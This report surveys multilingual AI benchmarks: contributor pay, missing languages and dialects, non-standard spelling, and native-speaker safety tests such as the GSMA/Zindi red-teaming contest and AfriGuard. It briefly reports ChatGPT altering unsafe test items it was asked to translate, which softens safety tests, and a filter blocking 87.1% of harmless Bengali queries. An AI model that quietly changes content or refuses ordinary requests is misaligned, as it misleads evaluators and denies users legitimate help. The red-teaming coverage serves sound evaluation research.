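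This defence depends on the improvement reaching the speakers. A company might use the test to improve its models only in languages with many paying customers, or to improve a model that most speakers can't afford. Authorship gives contributors no say in either decision. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues describe authorship as part of giving contributors ownership over their data, but CommonLID's open licence lets others use the data without asking contributors, who own it only in the sense that they are named as authors.

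Funders sometimes stand to gain from the projects they support. INCLUDE-2.0's supporters include Google.org and the Sony Group, along with Swiss and European public funders. Projects need this kind of support to pay contributors, and it is better than a company using the results without contributing. But contributors deciding whether to work for free should know who is funding the project, preferably before they start.

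### What projects disclose

INCLUDE-2.0 is unusual in publishing its pay rates. Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that only 17 gave details of pay. Just eight described the annotators, for example by where they came from or how much education they had. Researchers were the most common creators of the datasets, while community volunteers and crowdworkers were a small minority.

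Some papers may not mention pay because a few researchers wrote the test themselves and didn't think to say that there were no wages to report. But readers can't distinguish these projects from ones that paid outside contributors very little. Without knowing who the annotators were, readers also can't tell whether a test of everyday life in Nigeria reflects the whole country or only a few graduate students in Lagos.

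Uppadhyay and colleagues name CulturalBench, Aya and Uhuru as benchmarks that document their annotation well, and note that these three tend to be among the best fits for the local culture. They suggest that openness and validity go together. Three cases are weak evidence for that, and a team with enough time and money might do well at both without one causing the other. Disclosure is still worthwhile because it takes little work and lets outsiders check for themselves.

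A pay rate alone is not very informative, as the $770 example shows. A project should also report how long an item typically took, since the same rate can work out to $15 an hour or less than $5. The organisers could find this out by timing a few contributors during a pilot. They could also report how many people chose money and how many chose authorship, and what happened to those who did some work but fell short of the threshold. This would fit in a short paragraph, which the next group of contributors could read before deciding whether to take part.

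## Which languages, dialects and speakers are missed

Offers of pay or authorship don't attract contributors where nobody has heard of the project. The audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues is the most complete account of which languages lack tests. It covers 219 languages, and a few of them, including Hindi, Spanish and Swahili, appear in 19 or more datasets.

The audit also sorts tests into 15 kinds of task, such as translation, mathematics and coding. Languages at the highest resource level have tests for a median of 14 kinds, while the 160 languages at levels 0 to 2 typically have tests for one to three. At level 0, translation and classifying texts by topic or sentiment make up more than half of all testing. A speaker of a level 0 language can perhaps find out how well a model translates it, but probably not whether the model can follow instructions in it.

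An April draft of the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues reports that 48 of the 219 languages (22%) appear in only one dataset, and 82 (37%) appear in only one benchmark, which can contain several datasets. If that one test is faulty, there is no second test to reveal it. The October version gets one of its main figures wrong, giving the 48 languages with a single dataset as 37% of the total, or 36% elsewhere in the paper. The error probably arose when Uppadhyay and colleagues changed the wording from benchmarks to datasets, as they seem to have replaced the number of languages but kept the percentage.

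The differences between regions are even larger. In this table, the language counts come from the October version, and the pairs of datasets and languages come from a chart in the April draft.

| Region | Languages | Dataset-language pairs | Pairs per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45 | 695 | 15.4 |
| South Asia | 43 | 636 | 14.8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 62 | 543 | 8.8 |
| Central Asia | 9 | 60 | 6.7 |
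| Oceania | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Americas | 14 | 23 | 1.6 |

Sub-Saharan Africa has the most languages, but each appears in far fewer datasets than a typical European language. The audit found tests for only two of Oceania's more than 1,400 living languages. The figure for the Americas must exclude Spanish, which on its own appears in at least 19 datasets, so the 14 languages are presumably Indigenous languages and creoles.

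These numbers depend on which benchmarks the team chose. Fifteen of the 51 are specifically for Indian languages, which helps explain South Asia's high count. The list omits *Global PIQA* and both versions of INCLUDE, but adding INCLUDE-2.0 would do little for the regions with the lowest counts. INCLUDE-2.0 has 91 languages but no country in Oceania, and its only Indigenous language of the Americas is Guaraní, from Paraguay.

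### Coverage follows the networks

Recruiting through communities creates its own gaps. Romanou and colleagues thank Masakhane and SomosNLP, a community for language technology in Spanish, for finding contributors to INCLUDE-2.0. The collection is strong where these networks are active, in Africa and the Spanish-speaking world. But 19 of its 32 African languages come from Nigeria and Ghana. It has no questions from Senegal, Mali, Ivory Coast or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and its French questions come only from France and Canada.

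*Global PIQA* also relied on research networks and personal contacts, and its contributors belong to more than 180 universities and companies. A language with no NLP researchers among its speakers can be included in such a project only if someone already involved knows a speaker with time, an internet connection and an interest in AI tests.

Dialects without a settled spelling can also be missed. Oshiwambo is a group of eight dialects spoken in Namibia and Angola, whose speakers can understand one another. The test that Küpers plans covers Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, the two with standard written forms, school curricula and broadcasts. In Namibia's 2011 census, 49% of households mainly used an Oshiwambo dialect at home and 36% used one of these two, so the test leaves out the dialects of about a quarter of Oshiwambo-speaking households. These speakers will understand most of what a model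 writes in Oshindonga, but the test won't measure whether the model understands their dialects.

These gaps can hide serious weaknesses in models. To find local facts that current models seem not to know at all, Romanou and colleagues counted the questions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than guessing in both the original language and English. These made up 13.6% of all questions about fixed local facts, compared with 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria. Bad questions or bad English translations may account for part of the difference. Models may know just as little about Senegal or Mali, but we can see the problem in Ghana and Nigeria only because contributors there supplied thousands of questions.

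### One language, many countries

A language may have plenty of test questions but hardly any from most of the countries where people speak it. Of INCLUDE-2.0's 14,672 Spanish questions, 4,327 come from Spain. Only 1,090 come from Mexico, which has more than twice as many people, 20 come from Nicaragua, and none come from Guatemala or Honduras. About half of the questions labelled Arabic come from Jordan, so a model's average Arabic score largely reflects how well it does on Jordanian exams. Kuwait has 18 questions, and Iraq, Algeria and Sudan have none.

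Romanou and colleagues tested whether the country matters when the language stays the same. They gave 22 models the questions that depend on local rules, facts or customs, both in the original language and in English. For each country, they subtracted the average English score from the average original-language score, so a positive result means the models scored higher in the original language.

| Language | Country or territory | Questions | Original minus English (percentage points) |
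|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | China | 5,361 | +3.6 |
| Chinese | Hong Kong | 263 | −1.2 |
| Arabic | Egypt | 659 | +0.1 |
| Arabic | Morocco | 193 | −2.6 |
| Spanish | Costa Rica | 106 | +2.3 |
| Spanish | Spain | 3,961 | +0.2 |
| Spanish | Uruguay | 85 | −1.6 |
| Spanish | Panama | 40 | −4.4 |

The contrast between China and Hong Kong is the most convincing, because both have hundreds of questions or more. Panama's 4.4-point result is less reliable, because it amounts to fewer than two of 40 questions. Sixteen Spanish-speaking countries had enough questions for the comparison, and in five of them the result differed from the Spanish average by more than the margin of error. Chance alone would produce about one such country, so some of the variation is probably real. Most of the differences are small, however, and they show only how much the language of the question matters, not how much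 the models know about each country. The exams also cover different subjects in different countries.

A stronger reason to label questions by country is that laws and customs differ. *Global PIQA* marks the region by adding a region code to the language code where contributors wrote in a particular dialect. Its 136 natively written sets cover 113 languages, because some languages have separate sets for regional forms or scripts, such as Brazilian Portuguese. INCLUDE-2.0 goes further with Darija, the everyday Arabic of Morocco, and treats it as a separate language. It has 2,956 questions in Darija, about 15 times the number of Moroccan questions it labels as Arabic.

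### Spelling as people write it

Many languages have an official spelling that few people use. Piedmontese, an endangered language of north-western Italy with fewer than a million speakers, is one. Most of the Piedmontese text available to AI developers comes from the Piedmontese Wikipedia, which largely follows a standard spelling. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (Vico and Libovický, 2026) examines how models handle the language as people write it. Volunteers translated Italian sentences from FLORES+ in whatever spelling felt natural, producing 145 usable translations.

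Just over half of the volunteers (54%) thought that a standard existed for Piedmontese, and a quarter thought there was none. Only 11% said that people follow it when they write. The questionnaire used "grammar" and "spelling" interchangeably, so these answers are a little hard to interpret, but a test in standard Piedmontese would clearly not look like the messages most of these volunteers send.

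Free spelling makes scoring difficult. For "It is the biggest acquisition in eBay's history", one volunteer wrote *A l'è la pi granda aquisission ënt la stòria d'ebay*. Google's Gemma model wrote *A l'é la pì gròssa acquisission an la stòria d'eBay*. Vico and Libovický consider the model's sentence understandable, but a program that compares its letters and words with the volunteer's version deducts points for nearly every difference. On average, the untranslated Italian sentences were closer to the volunteers' Piedmontese than the models' translations were, so copying the Italian would have scored higher than the models' translations.

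Tasks with a fixed set of answers avoid this problem. When the models only had to name the topic of a sentence, Gemini scored 0.82 out of 1 in Piedmontese and 0.90 in Italian. Only about 75 sentences had topic labels, so the gap could be due to chance. The models seem to understand Piedmontese fairly well, and the translation scores are weak evidence of how well they write it.

Whether a test uses a language's standard form or everyday writing should depend on what the model is for. A model that drafts school materials or official letters should follow the standard, and its test can too. A chatbot for the public has to understand people who write as they speak, so its test questions should use everyday spelling, from several regions if possible. Any spelling that local readers accept should count as correct in a model's replies. That usually means paying people to judge the replies or collecting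 several reference answers, which costs more than automatic scoring against a single answer.

People also mix languages, and test writers often remove the mixing. In Küpers's planned test, 30 of the 600 items check how translators and models handle English loanwords in Oshiwambo. Mixing with Afrikaans, also common in Namibia, is underrepresented, and Küpers invites speakers to propose items for it. Another 180 items come from real WhatsApp messages to an AI assistant, but the team rewrites them in clean English to protect users' privacy, which removes any language mixing. Samiksha, the Indian project, could keep its mixed Hindi and English as typed because its writers invented their questions and had no private messages to protect.

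### Who speaks for a language

People who answer an online call are often younger than their community as a whole, as Aya's volunteers were. Vico and Libovický recruited volunteers for Piedmontese through Instagram pages, friends and relatives. Most were between 20 and 30, although older people are more likely to speak the language. Most mainly used Italian, and few called Piedmontese their native language, though most rated their command of it as good or perfect.

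In a language that children have stopped learning, a speaker's age affects the wording as well as the topics. A 25-year-old who mainly speaks Italian may use more Italian-like words and grammar than a grandparent would. Translating from Italian also pushed the volunteers' wording closer to Italian. The models' good results on the topic task may therefore partly reflect Piedmontese that is unusually close to Italian.

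Emigrants are another group that online recruitment reaches easily. A few of the Piedmontese respondents gave English or Icelandic as their main language, so some probably live abroad. They can write good sentences in Piedmontese but might be a poor source for questions about current prices in Turin. The dataset does not cover the Piedmontese spoken in Argentina, where emigrants took the language generations ago.

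Küpers is unusually open about this problem, calling the raters a "self-selected pool". About 40 volunteers who already support the Ongiini AI project, which runs the WhatsApp assistant, will judge the translations. Küpers plans to hide which system produced each translation and to show the translations in random order. Each session will include a few translations of known quality, so that the team can discard the ratings of people who judge these badly. Where possible, one or two academics from outside the project will rate the same items.

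These are sensible precautions against favouritism and carelessness, but they can't make up for people who aren't in the pool. The volunteers come from northern Namibia, and both translators live in Namibia. Yet Küpers cites an estimate of roughly a million Oshikwanyama speakers in Angola's Cunene Province, where people's other language is Portuguese rather than English. If Angolans use different words for a clinic or a school, nobody in the rating sessions may notice. The pool also excludes people who don't use WhatsApp or can't read.

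The audit's figures on annotators suggest that these problems are widespread, though the records are poor. In South and Central Asia, native speakers annotated about half of the dataset-language pairs. In Sub-Saharan Africa they annotated about 45%, and for many other pairs the papers don't report whether they did. The Americas have the lowest documented share and also the fewest tests per language.

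Recruiting a wider range of people wouldn't help exam collections represent minority views on history or religion, because examiners would still have set the accepted answers.

### More languages is not always better

Adding a language to a benchmark is useful only if the test works. INCLUDE-2.0 counts Galician and Oromo among its 91 languages, but its tests in both may be faulty. Galician is closely related to Portuguese, yet Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, answered only 32% of the 350 Galician questions correctly, compared with 90% of the Dutch ones. Guessing would score 25%. Differences in exam difficulty are unlikely to explain so large a gap, and the most likely explanation is a fault in the questions or the accepted answers. In Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, the best of the tested models scored 27%, which is not clearly better than guessing. Either none of the models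 understands the questions or the data is faulty, as the Lingala part of IrokoBench seems to be.

Uppadhyay and colleagues worry that multilingual testing could become "performative", with a long list of languages suggesting support that hardly exists. A company's claim to have tested its model in Galician could be worse for Galician speakers than no claim, because it suggests that someone has already checked how well the model handles the language.

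Some communities may not want a public test, and the director of Masakhane's hub thinks projects should respect and record such a refusal. A public test is very hard to take back, since anyone can copy the items once they are online. Some of the subjects organisers like best are also the most sensitive. *Global PIQA* suggested religion and folklore as topics, and INCLUDE-2.0 has a category for knowledge found mainly in local sources. In some communities, only certain people are allowed to tell a particular story or describe a ritual, and a test question about it would make it public.

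Küpers, by contrast, presents an open licence as protection against companies absorbing work like the Oshiwambo test without acknowledgement. The test will carry a licence that lets anyone use it as long as they credit the test and its translators. This suits speakers who want recognition and better tools, but it does not help a community that wants to keep its material to itself, because the licence allows almost any use that gives credit.

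The audit does not distinguish languages that nobody has asked about from languages whose speakers refused. This matters especially for the Indigenous languages of the Americas and Oceania, where the audit's gaps are largest. A campaign to fill every gap would put pressure on people who had already said no. As a simple improvement, surveys like this one could record a refusal as an answer, with no expectation that anyone will ask again the next year.

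The case against refusing is that models will produce the language anyway. According to Küpers, leading chatbots write something that looks like Oshiwambo when asked, although Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator don't offer it and no benchmark has measured its quality. Speakers who get bad health advice from such a chatbot have only anecdotes to support their complaints. A community could instead keep a private test, run models on it and publish only the scores. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers, so the questions would stay fully private only if the community tested models it can download and run itself.

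### What might fill the gaps

Quotas are easier to apply to questions than to people. Thirteen of the 20 countries in INCLUDE-2.0's Spanish data have at least 250 questions. Drawing 250 from each would stop Spain from dominating the score, though the other seven countries would drop out or have very uncertain results. *Global PIQA* already uses the same number of items for every variety. But equal numbers of questions don't bring in different writers, since graduate students in one city could fill a quota of 100 questions.

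Rewards for scarce contributions have a weak record, as SEA-VL's extra points for photographs showed. Regional organisers may help more, since they can approach people who would never see an online call. But Aya's low European share shows that they don't guarantee results.

Collecting speech looks more promising, especially for languages without a settled spelling. Vico and Libovický mention AlpiLinK, a project that asks people in the Italian Alps to record themselves speaking their regional languages. It has 5,442 sentences in Piedmontese, nearly 40 times as many as their own written collection. AlpiLinK is a larger project that has run for years, so the method may explain only part of the difference. Still, speakers don't have to choose a spelling or use a special keyboard, and people who can't write can take part. Recordings also preserve tone, which everyday Oshiwambo spelling leaves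 out. Spelling becomes a problem again if someone has to transcribe the speech for a text-only model, but testing models on the audio itself would avoid this.

Projects can also offer smaller tasks that don't require writing. Many people understand Piedmontese but don't write it, so the Piedmontese questionnaire let respondents skip the translation and still review someone else's. Of 200 responses, 55 had no valid translation, and these people would have contributed nothing to a project that accepted only written items. Native speakers can also help by listening to a question and saying whether it sounds right.

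Paid fieldwork is the most direct way to reach older and rural speakers, but there is little evidence on how well it works for writing tests. Payment alone is not enough, since Samiksha's paid writers were nearly all university-educated. Someone also has to travel to the speakers, explain the task in person and write down their answers.

Visiting older speakers need not be prohibitively expensive. Suppose a fieldworker visits 20 of them for an hour each and gets five usable questions per visit. If travel and transcription take another two hours per visit and everyone is paid $10 an hour, the speakers earn $200 and the fieldworker $600, a total of $800 for 100 questions, plus transport. One person writing 100 questions at a desk, at ten minutes each, would cost about $170. Much of the extra money would pay for travel time, so visiting several people in one village would reduce the cost.

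Better records would help organisers decide whom to visit next. Küpers plans to publish totals for the raters' dialects, regions, age bands and professions, and for how many regularly use the assistant. Projects could do the same for the people who write the questions. Readers could then see if nobody over 40 wrote questions for a language, or if every contributor lived in the capital.

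## Safety tests written by native speakers

Multilingual tests rarely cover safety. Safety tests usually check that a model refuses harmful requests but still answers harmless ones. An audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues found only about 25 dataset-language pairs on safety or toxicity, nearly all in languages at the higher resource levels.

The real number must be higher, because the audit covers only 51 benchmarks. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 27 safety benchmarks, one of which, MuTox, covers 30 languages. But their review shows the same neglect. Only seven of the 27 focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general benchmarks they included.

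### Why harm is hard to translate

Harmful language depends heavily on where people use it, while an arithmetic problem is much the same in Hausa as in English. An ordinary word may be a slur against one ethnic group, and a translator working from English insults would never find it. Rumours about a disease or an election circulate in particular places. A chatbot may present a dangerous home remedy as sound advice if its training data contains little about that remedy. Laws differ too, so advice that is safe in one country may get someone arrested in another.

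A translated request also keeps the aims and circumstances of whoever wrote the original. Mustafa and Wu describe CultureGuard, a dataset that replaces American Social Security numbers with Aadhaar, India's identity number, but keeps a Western list of harms. The resulting requests look Indian, but they may not be ones that anyone in India would make. By contrast, IndoSafety adds seven kinds of harm specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and misreadings of the state philosophy, Pancasila. It also reports that models which seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in local languages such as Javanese.

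Translation software can also interfere with a safety test. ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe items from SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English, and altered some of the unsafe answers, so the SafetyBench team switched to another program. If nobody notices such changes, the translated test will be milder than the original and make models look safer than they are.

Mustafa and Wu also scored each benchmark on nine qualities, such as how well it covers dialects. These scores are rough, because one author gave nearly all of them, and when a second author rescored 12 benchmarks, the two scores matched exactly only 51% of the time. The translation problems are better established, because the benchmarks' own makers reported them. Tests written by native speakers have weaknesses too. For example, about two-thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, an Arabic safety test, came from Egypt.

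### Global and local harms

Cohere Labs paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write harmful prompts for its Aya Red-teaming dataset. Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The lab tried to separate harms that people recognise everywhere from those that outsiders may miss. Cohere Labs' *Aya Datasets* lists about 7,420 prompts, or a little over 900 per language on average.

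The annotators translated each prompt into English, classified it using nine categories of harm and labelled it "global" or "local". *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), which introduced the dataset, defines a global harm as one that people across the world understand and accept as harmful, and a local harm as one that takes deeper knowledge of a culture or its history to grasp fully. The documentation of the testing toolkit PyRIT lists the categories, which include hate speech, self-harm, discrimination and harassment. Prompts in any category can have either label.

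These labels help explain a model's failures. If a model handles global harms well in Hindi but fails on local ones, it probably lacks knowledge of India. If it fails on both in Hindi but handles both well in English, its safety training has probably not carried over to Hindi.

This labelling is difficult because annotators have to guess what people elsewhere know. Someone who grew up hearing a particular insult may not realise that foreigners wouldn't recognise it. With only two labels, annotators also can't mark a harm as familiar across a whole region but unknown elsewhere. Some harms that people recognise everywhere, such as domestic violence, still need a local answer because a useful reply depends on the country's laws and helplines.

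In *Translating Safety*, Cohere concluded from its research that including more languages in safety work can bring gains in all contexts. The Aya prompts could not test this for languages such as Swahili or Yoruba because they cover only eight languages, none of them native to Sub-Saharan Africa.

### Google's Amplify Initiative

*Amplify Initiative* (2025) describes a pilot that researchers from Google and Uganda's Makerere University ran in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. They recruited people who deal with harm at work, including nurses, teachers, lawyers, bankers and religious leaders. The team trained 259 people through workshops and an Android app, and 155 of them wrote the dataset's 8,091 queries, about 52 each.

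The writers had to come up with queries likely to draw an unsafe reply from a chatbot. They labelled each one by topic, by type of risk (such as misinformation or stereotypes) and by the social group it concerned. The app warned them if a query closely resembled an existing one. Afterwards, team members who knew the language and region translated the queries and checked that they made sense and were relevant, with some help from AI tools. Checking was hardest in languages such as Luganda and Igbo, which have few digital dictionaries.

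More than 60% of the queries are in English. The rest are in Akan, Luganda, Swahili, Chichewa, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin. Many professionals in these countries work in English, so the English queries were originally written in English, not translated. They mostly concern formal sectors such as health, education and law, while more than 60% of the queries in African languages are about health, work, or culture and religion. A dataset with only the English queries would have covered less of everyday life.

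The team found out what worries people but did not report testing any model. Stereotypes about men and mental health came up in all five countries, and 92 queries concerned the education of disabled pupils. Writers also referred to local customs, historical laws and named ethnic groups that a general list of harms would not include.

The organisers' choices limited what the writers could cover. The team took most of its topics from international bodies such as the World Health Organization, and later found that the list did not capture the role of traditional practices in health care. Busy senior professionals were hard to recruit, so the team turned to younger ones with at least three years' experience, and the quality of the queries dropped slightly. Many participants would have preferred to speak their queries rather than type them.

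### The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark

The largest recent project in this area used a competition. GSMA, the trade association for mobile phone operators, announced the competition in March 2026 with Zindi, a platform for data science contests (GSMA, 2026). Zindi accepted entries from 20 March to 19 April. More than 1,200 people signed up, and 320 of them submitted 42,329 prompts, an average of 132 each.

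Participants wrote a prompt in one of 18 African languages, added an English version and ran it on one of the listed models, all open and made for African languages. They then submitted the prompt with the model's reply and labels for the type of risk. The organisers accepted 4,216 prompts from 307 participants, about one in ten of the prompts submitted, and published them on 29 July.

tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) is wrong about the number of languages. The eight in its headline are the most common ones on the release page, GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, and their shares add up to 95%. This table combines the shares with the model that Zindi listed for each language.

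| Language | Share of prompts | Approximate number | Listed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 33.4% | 1,410 | Pawa-Gemma-Swahili-2B |
| Hausa | 21.6% | 910 | N-ATLaS |
| Yoruba | 14.1% | 590 | N-ATLaS |
| Igbo | 9.3% | 390 | N-ATLaS |
| Zulu | 6.4% | 270 | InkubaLM-0.4B |
| Afrikaans | 3.7% | 160 | InkubaLM-0.4B |
| Amharic | 3.3% | 140 | Amharic LLaMA |
| Akan | 3.2% | 130 | ABENA |
| Ten other languages and mixed-language prompts | 5.0% | 210 | Mainly AfroLM |

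The ten other languages have at most about 20 prompts each, too few to judge a model in any of them. The choice of models may partly explain the low counts. AfroLM was the only model listed for seven languages, including Shona, Wolof and Lingala, and none of those seven reached the top eight.

The most common categories are harmful instructions (14.5%), illegal activity (13.0%), misinformation and cybersecurity (9.3% each), and unsafe medical advice (7.7%). GSMA does not report how many of the prompts depend on local knowledge. One of the four scoring criteria combined "cultural specificity" with "non-triviality", so a prompt could probably be included without any local content.

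Native speakers also may not have written all the prompts. The contest was open to anyone in the world, and Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) sets no language requirement in its rules. Most participants probably knew the language they chose, but someone could have written a prompt in English and translated it.

### AI judges and repeated tests

In *Final Scores Are Live*, Zindi staff member meganomaly (2026) gives the organisers' account of the checks. Software first removed incomplete entries and near-duplicates. Two AI models, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, then scored each prompt out of 20, and a third, Claude Sonnet, settled disagreements. The scores were based on whether the prompt targeted a real risk and was more than trivial, whether the reply showed a failure, and whether the labels were right. Finally, the organisers ran the prompts again and kept only those that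 reliably produced the same unsafe behaviour.

During the contest, meganomaly (2026) told participants in *Feedback on Final Evaluation* that humans would do the final evaluation. The later account mentions no human reviewers. People may still have supervised the process, but there is no sign that a Hausa speaker read the Hausa prompts. This is a serious gap, since AI judges have proved unreliable in several of the languages where researchers have compared them with people. Aya Expanse covers 23 languages, but none of the eight in the table. The judges could also use the English versions, but those can't show whether the original sounds natural or even means the same thing.

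Rerunning the prompts is the strongest part of the process, because it shows that a real model failed. It also limits what the benchmark can measure. Every accepted prompt had already caused one of the listed models, some of them very small, to fail, so those models would do badly on the benchmark by design. A newer model would look safer in comparison, even if it had weaknesses that the participants could not have found.

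The benchmark also consists entirely of harmful prompts, so a model that refused every request in Swahili would get a perfect score. Mustafa and Wu found that only five of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed systematically measure the refusal of harmless requests. In one study they cite, a type of filter meant to stop attacks blocked 87.1% of harmless queries in Bengali.

GSMA released no model results with the benchmark. As tech.africa pointed out, developers therefore have a set of tests but no failure rate for any model.

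### Whether the prizes rewarded volume

The five prizes were $2,000, $1,300, $800, $500 and $400. Teams could have up to four members, so at most 20 of the 307 contributors won money. The prize fund comes to about $1.19 per accepted prompt, or 12 cents per submitted prompt. Under the rules, anyone may use the challenge data, even commercially, if they give credit and share adapted versions on the same terms.

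At first, the scoring rewarded volume. Four days after entries opened, meganomaly (2026) announced in *Scoring Update* that repeated prompts would no longer raise a score. In the replies, one participant reported that an entry with an invented model response had passed the automatic check. Another urged the organisers to run every prompt on their own servers. By 13 April the organisers had promised to rerun the prompts, so the complaints may have improved the benchmark.

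In the end, the organisers scored only the strongest submission from each participant or team, using this formula:

score = 55% quality + 20% diversity + 15% reproducibility + 10% effort

Diversity meant covering more languages, types of risk and kinds of prompt. The organisers did not define effort. Suppose each part is scored out of 100, and two entries both get 90 for reproducibility. One has a few excellent prompts and gets 90 for quality but 30 for diversity and effort, for a total of 72. The other has many decent prompts and gets 75 for quality and 90 for diversity and effort, for a total of about 82. Under this formula, a broad entry could beat one with better but less varied prompts, though submitting the same idea 50 times would not have helped.

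This way of awarding prizes makes sense for a benchmark that needs variety, but it also rewards people for working in several languages, and few people write equally well in all the languages they know. A separate prize for each language would have suited native speakers better and might have brought in more prompts in Wolof or Shona.

### Exposure to harmful material

Writing a safety test means thinking up harmful requests and often reading a model's replies. The average participant in the Zindi contest submitted 132 prompts, each with a reply that was unsafe or presented as unsafe. The contest rules cover teams, cheating and bank transfers in detail but do not mention breaks, support or a way to avoid distressing subjects.

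Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) took more care with *AfriGuard*, a dataset made largely by Masakhane members. They told annotators in advance what kinds of material to expect and had them sign consent forms. The annotators received safety training, extra time, optional breaks and access to support, and their pay was above the average daily wage in their countries. Co-author Louis Powell is GSMA's director of AI initiatives, so GSMA may be able to use this experience in any future contest.

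Azime and colleagues also had an AI model, Grok 3, write the prompts, partly to spare people from writing them. Grok produced scenarios set in particular African countries, then wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts in English for each scenario. Three speakers from the relevant country labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe. Google's software translated the prompts into ten African languages, and annotators reviewed the translations and corrected them where necessary.

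This reduced people's exposure to unsafe prompts, but the annotators still had to read about 1,000 per language. It also brought back some of the problems of translation. The scenarios are local and native speakers checked them, but a model wrote the original wording in English.

AfriGuard reports results for ten models. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated how well they handled the prompts in African languages and in English. Half the prompts are safe, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

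| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

The judge and the top model both come from OpenAI, which may have helped that model's score. This possible bias is less likely to explain the large drops for the smaller models. Azime and colleagues found that these models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their replies were garbled or incomplete. A test that counted every unhelpful reply as a refusal would make such models look safe, and they might become more dangerous as their command of the language improved.

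Checkers can be hard to find even when a machine does most of the writing. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), another African safety test, used synthetic text to expand queries written by people. It relied on a single native speaker to check the translations for some languages and had no one to check them for seven others.

### Legal risk

Writing safety tests may endanger some contributors as well as distress them. In the Amplify pilot, some participants in Uganda worried about repercussions if they wrote queries about sexual orientation. The paper treats this as social desirability bias, the tendency to avoid saying things that others disapprove of. That may understate the danger, because Uganda passed a severe law against homosexuality in 2023. In other countries, a prompt containing hate speech or insults to a religion might get its writer into trouble, even if it was written to test a model.

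This fear also distorts the test. If Ugandan writers avoid the subject, nobody finds out whether a chatbot gives gay Ugandans dangerous advice or repeats threats against them. Ugandans living abroad could write those prompts more safely, though they may know less about current conditions.

Public credit, which contributors to other tests usually want, can increase the risk. The *Amplify Initiative* paper names its data authors in an appendix, although the app was designed not to hold identifying details. AfriGuard names three annotators for each language, but they labelled and corrected machine-written prompts. Zindi asks winners for proof of identity and address, so even people who enter under a username have to reveal their name to collect a prize.

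A project could reduce the risk by asking contributors whether they want to be named and storing their names separately from the prompts. It could also let them refuse any subject without losing pay, much as Samiksha's writers could skip topics. A local lawyer should read the list of subjects before anyone starts writing, because contributors can't be expected to know whether a research purpose would protect them in court.

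## What happens to the tests after release

After release, anyone can run a model on a test and publish the score. Some closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, average over 90% on both the native and translated questions in *Global PIQA*, the test of everyday common sense. The best downloadable model in the comparison, Gemma 4 31B, averages 85% on the native questions and 82% on the translated ones.

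### Languages where every model does badly

These averages hide a few languages in which no model does well. On the translated questions, the best closed model scores 68 points higher in its strongest language than in its weakest. The table below shows the highest score any model reached in ten of the weakest languages.

Guessing earns 50% on the native questions but only 25% on the translated ones, so the adjusted figures put guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100:

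adjusted score = 100 × (score − guessing) / (100 − guessing)

| Language | Translated questions | Adjusted | Native questions | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 11 | 65% | 30 |
| Idoma | 37% | 16 | 75% | 50 |
| Isoko | 60% | 47 | 96% | 92 |
| Urhobo | 66% | 55 | 89% | 78 |
| Lingala | 92% | 89 | 72% | 44 |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 93 | 76% | 52 |
| Zarma | – | – | 79% | 58 |
| Sundanese | – | – | 70% | 40 |
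| Meitei | – | – | 63% | 26 |
| Burushaski | – | – | 59% | 18 |

Models seem to handle Lingala and Plateau Malagasy better than the local cultures. In these languages, they score about 20 points lower on the native questions than on the translated ones before the adjustment, and more than 40 points lower after it.

The first four languages in the table, all from Nigeria, show the opposite pattern. Isoko is the strangest case, with 96% on the native questions and 60% on the translated ones. A model that couldn't read Isoko would not get 96%, so either the native questions were very easy or something is wrong with the translations.

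The lowest scores may be no better than guessing. A model that guessed on all 100 Burushaski questions would get 59 or more right about one time in 22. With many models in the comparison, at least one would probably do that well by chance. The same is true of the 33% in Ekpeye. These figures are not enough to conclude that any model understands either language.

### Facts that only local sources record

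INCLUDE-2.0, the large collection of exam questions, separates facts about a place that appear in international sources from those found mainly in local sources. Romanou and colleagues found that every model did worse on the local facts, with four leading closed models scoring an average of 14.5 points lower.

| Model | Widely documented facts | Local facts | Drop | Local facts, asked in English |
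|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 75.2% | 11.2 | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% | 72.5% | 13.6 | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 67.0% | 16.3 | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.4% | 62.5% | 16.9 | 55.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B (downloadable) | 80.0% | 57.0% | 23.0 | 51.0% |

GPT-5.5 sorted the questions, and it may have labelled facts as local because it didn't recognise them. If that were the main cause of the drop, GPT-5.5 should have the largest drop in the table. It has the second smallest, which suggests that the difference between the two kinds of fact is real.

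Surprisingly, the last column shows that all five models did better on local facts when the question was in the original language than in English. Bad translations explain some of this gap, since Gemini also lost 5.6 points in English on questions that need no local knowledge. Subtracting each model's loss on those questions still leaves the four closed models 5 to 8 points better in the original language. A Ghanaian user who switches to English may therefore get a worse answer about Ghana. Most downloadable models, however, did better in English.

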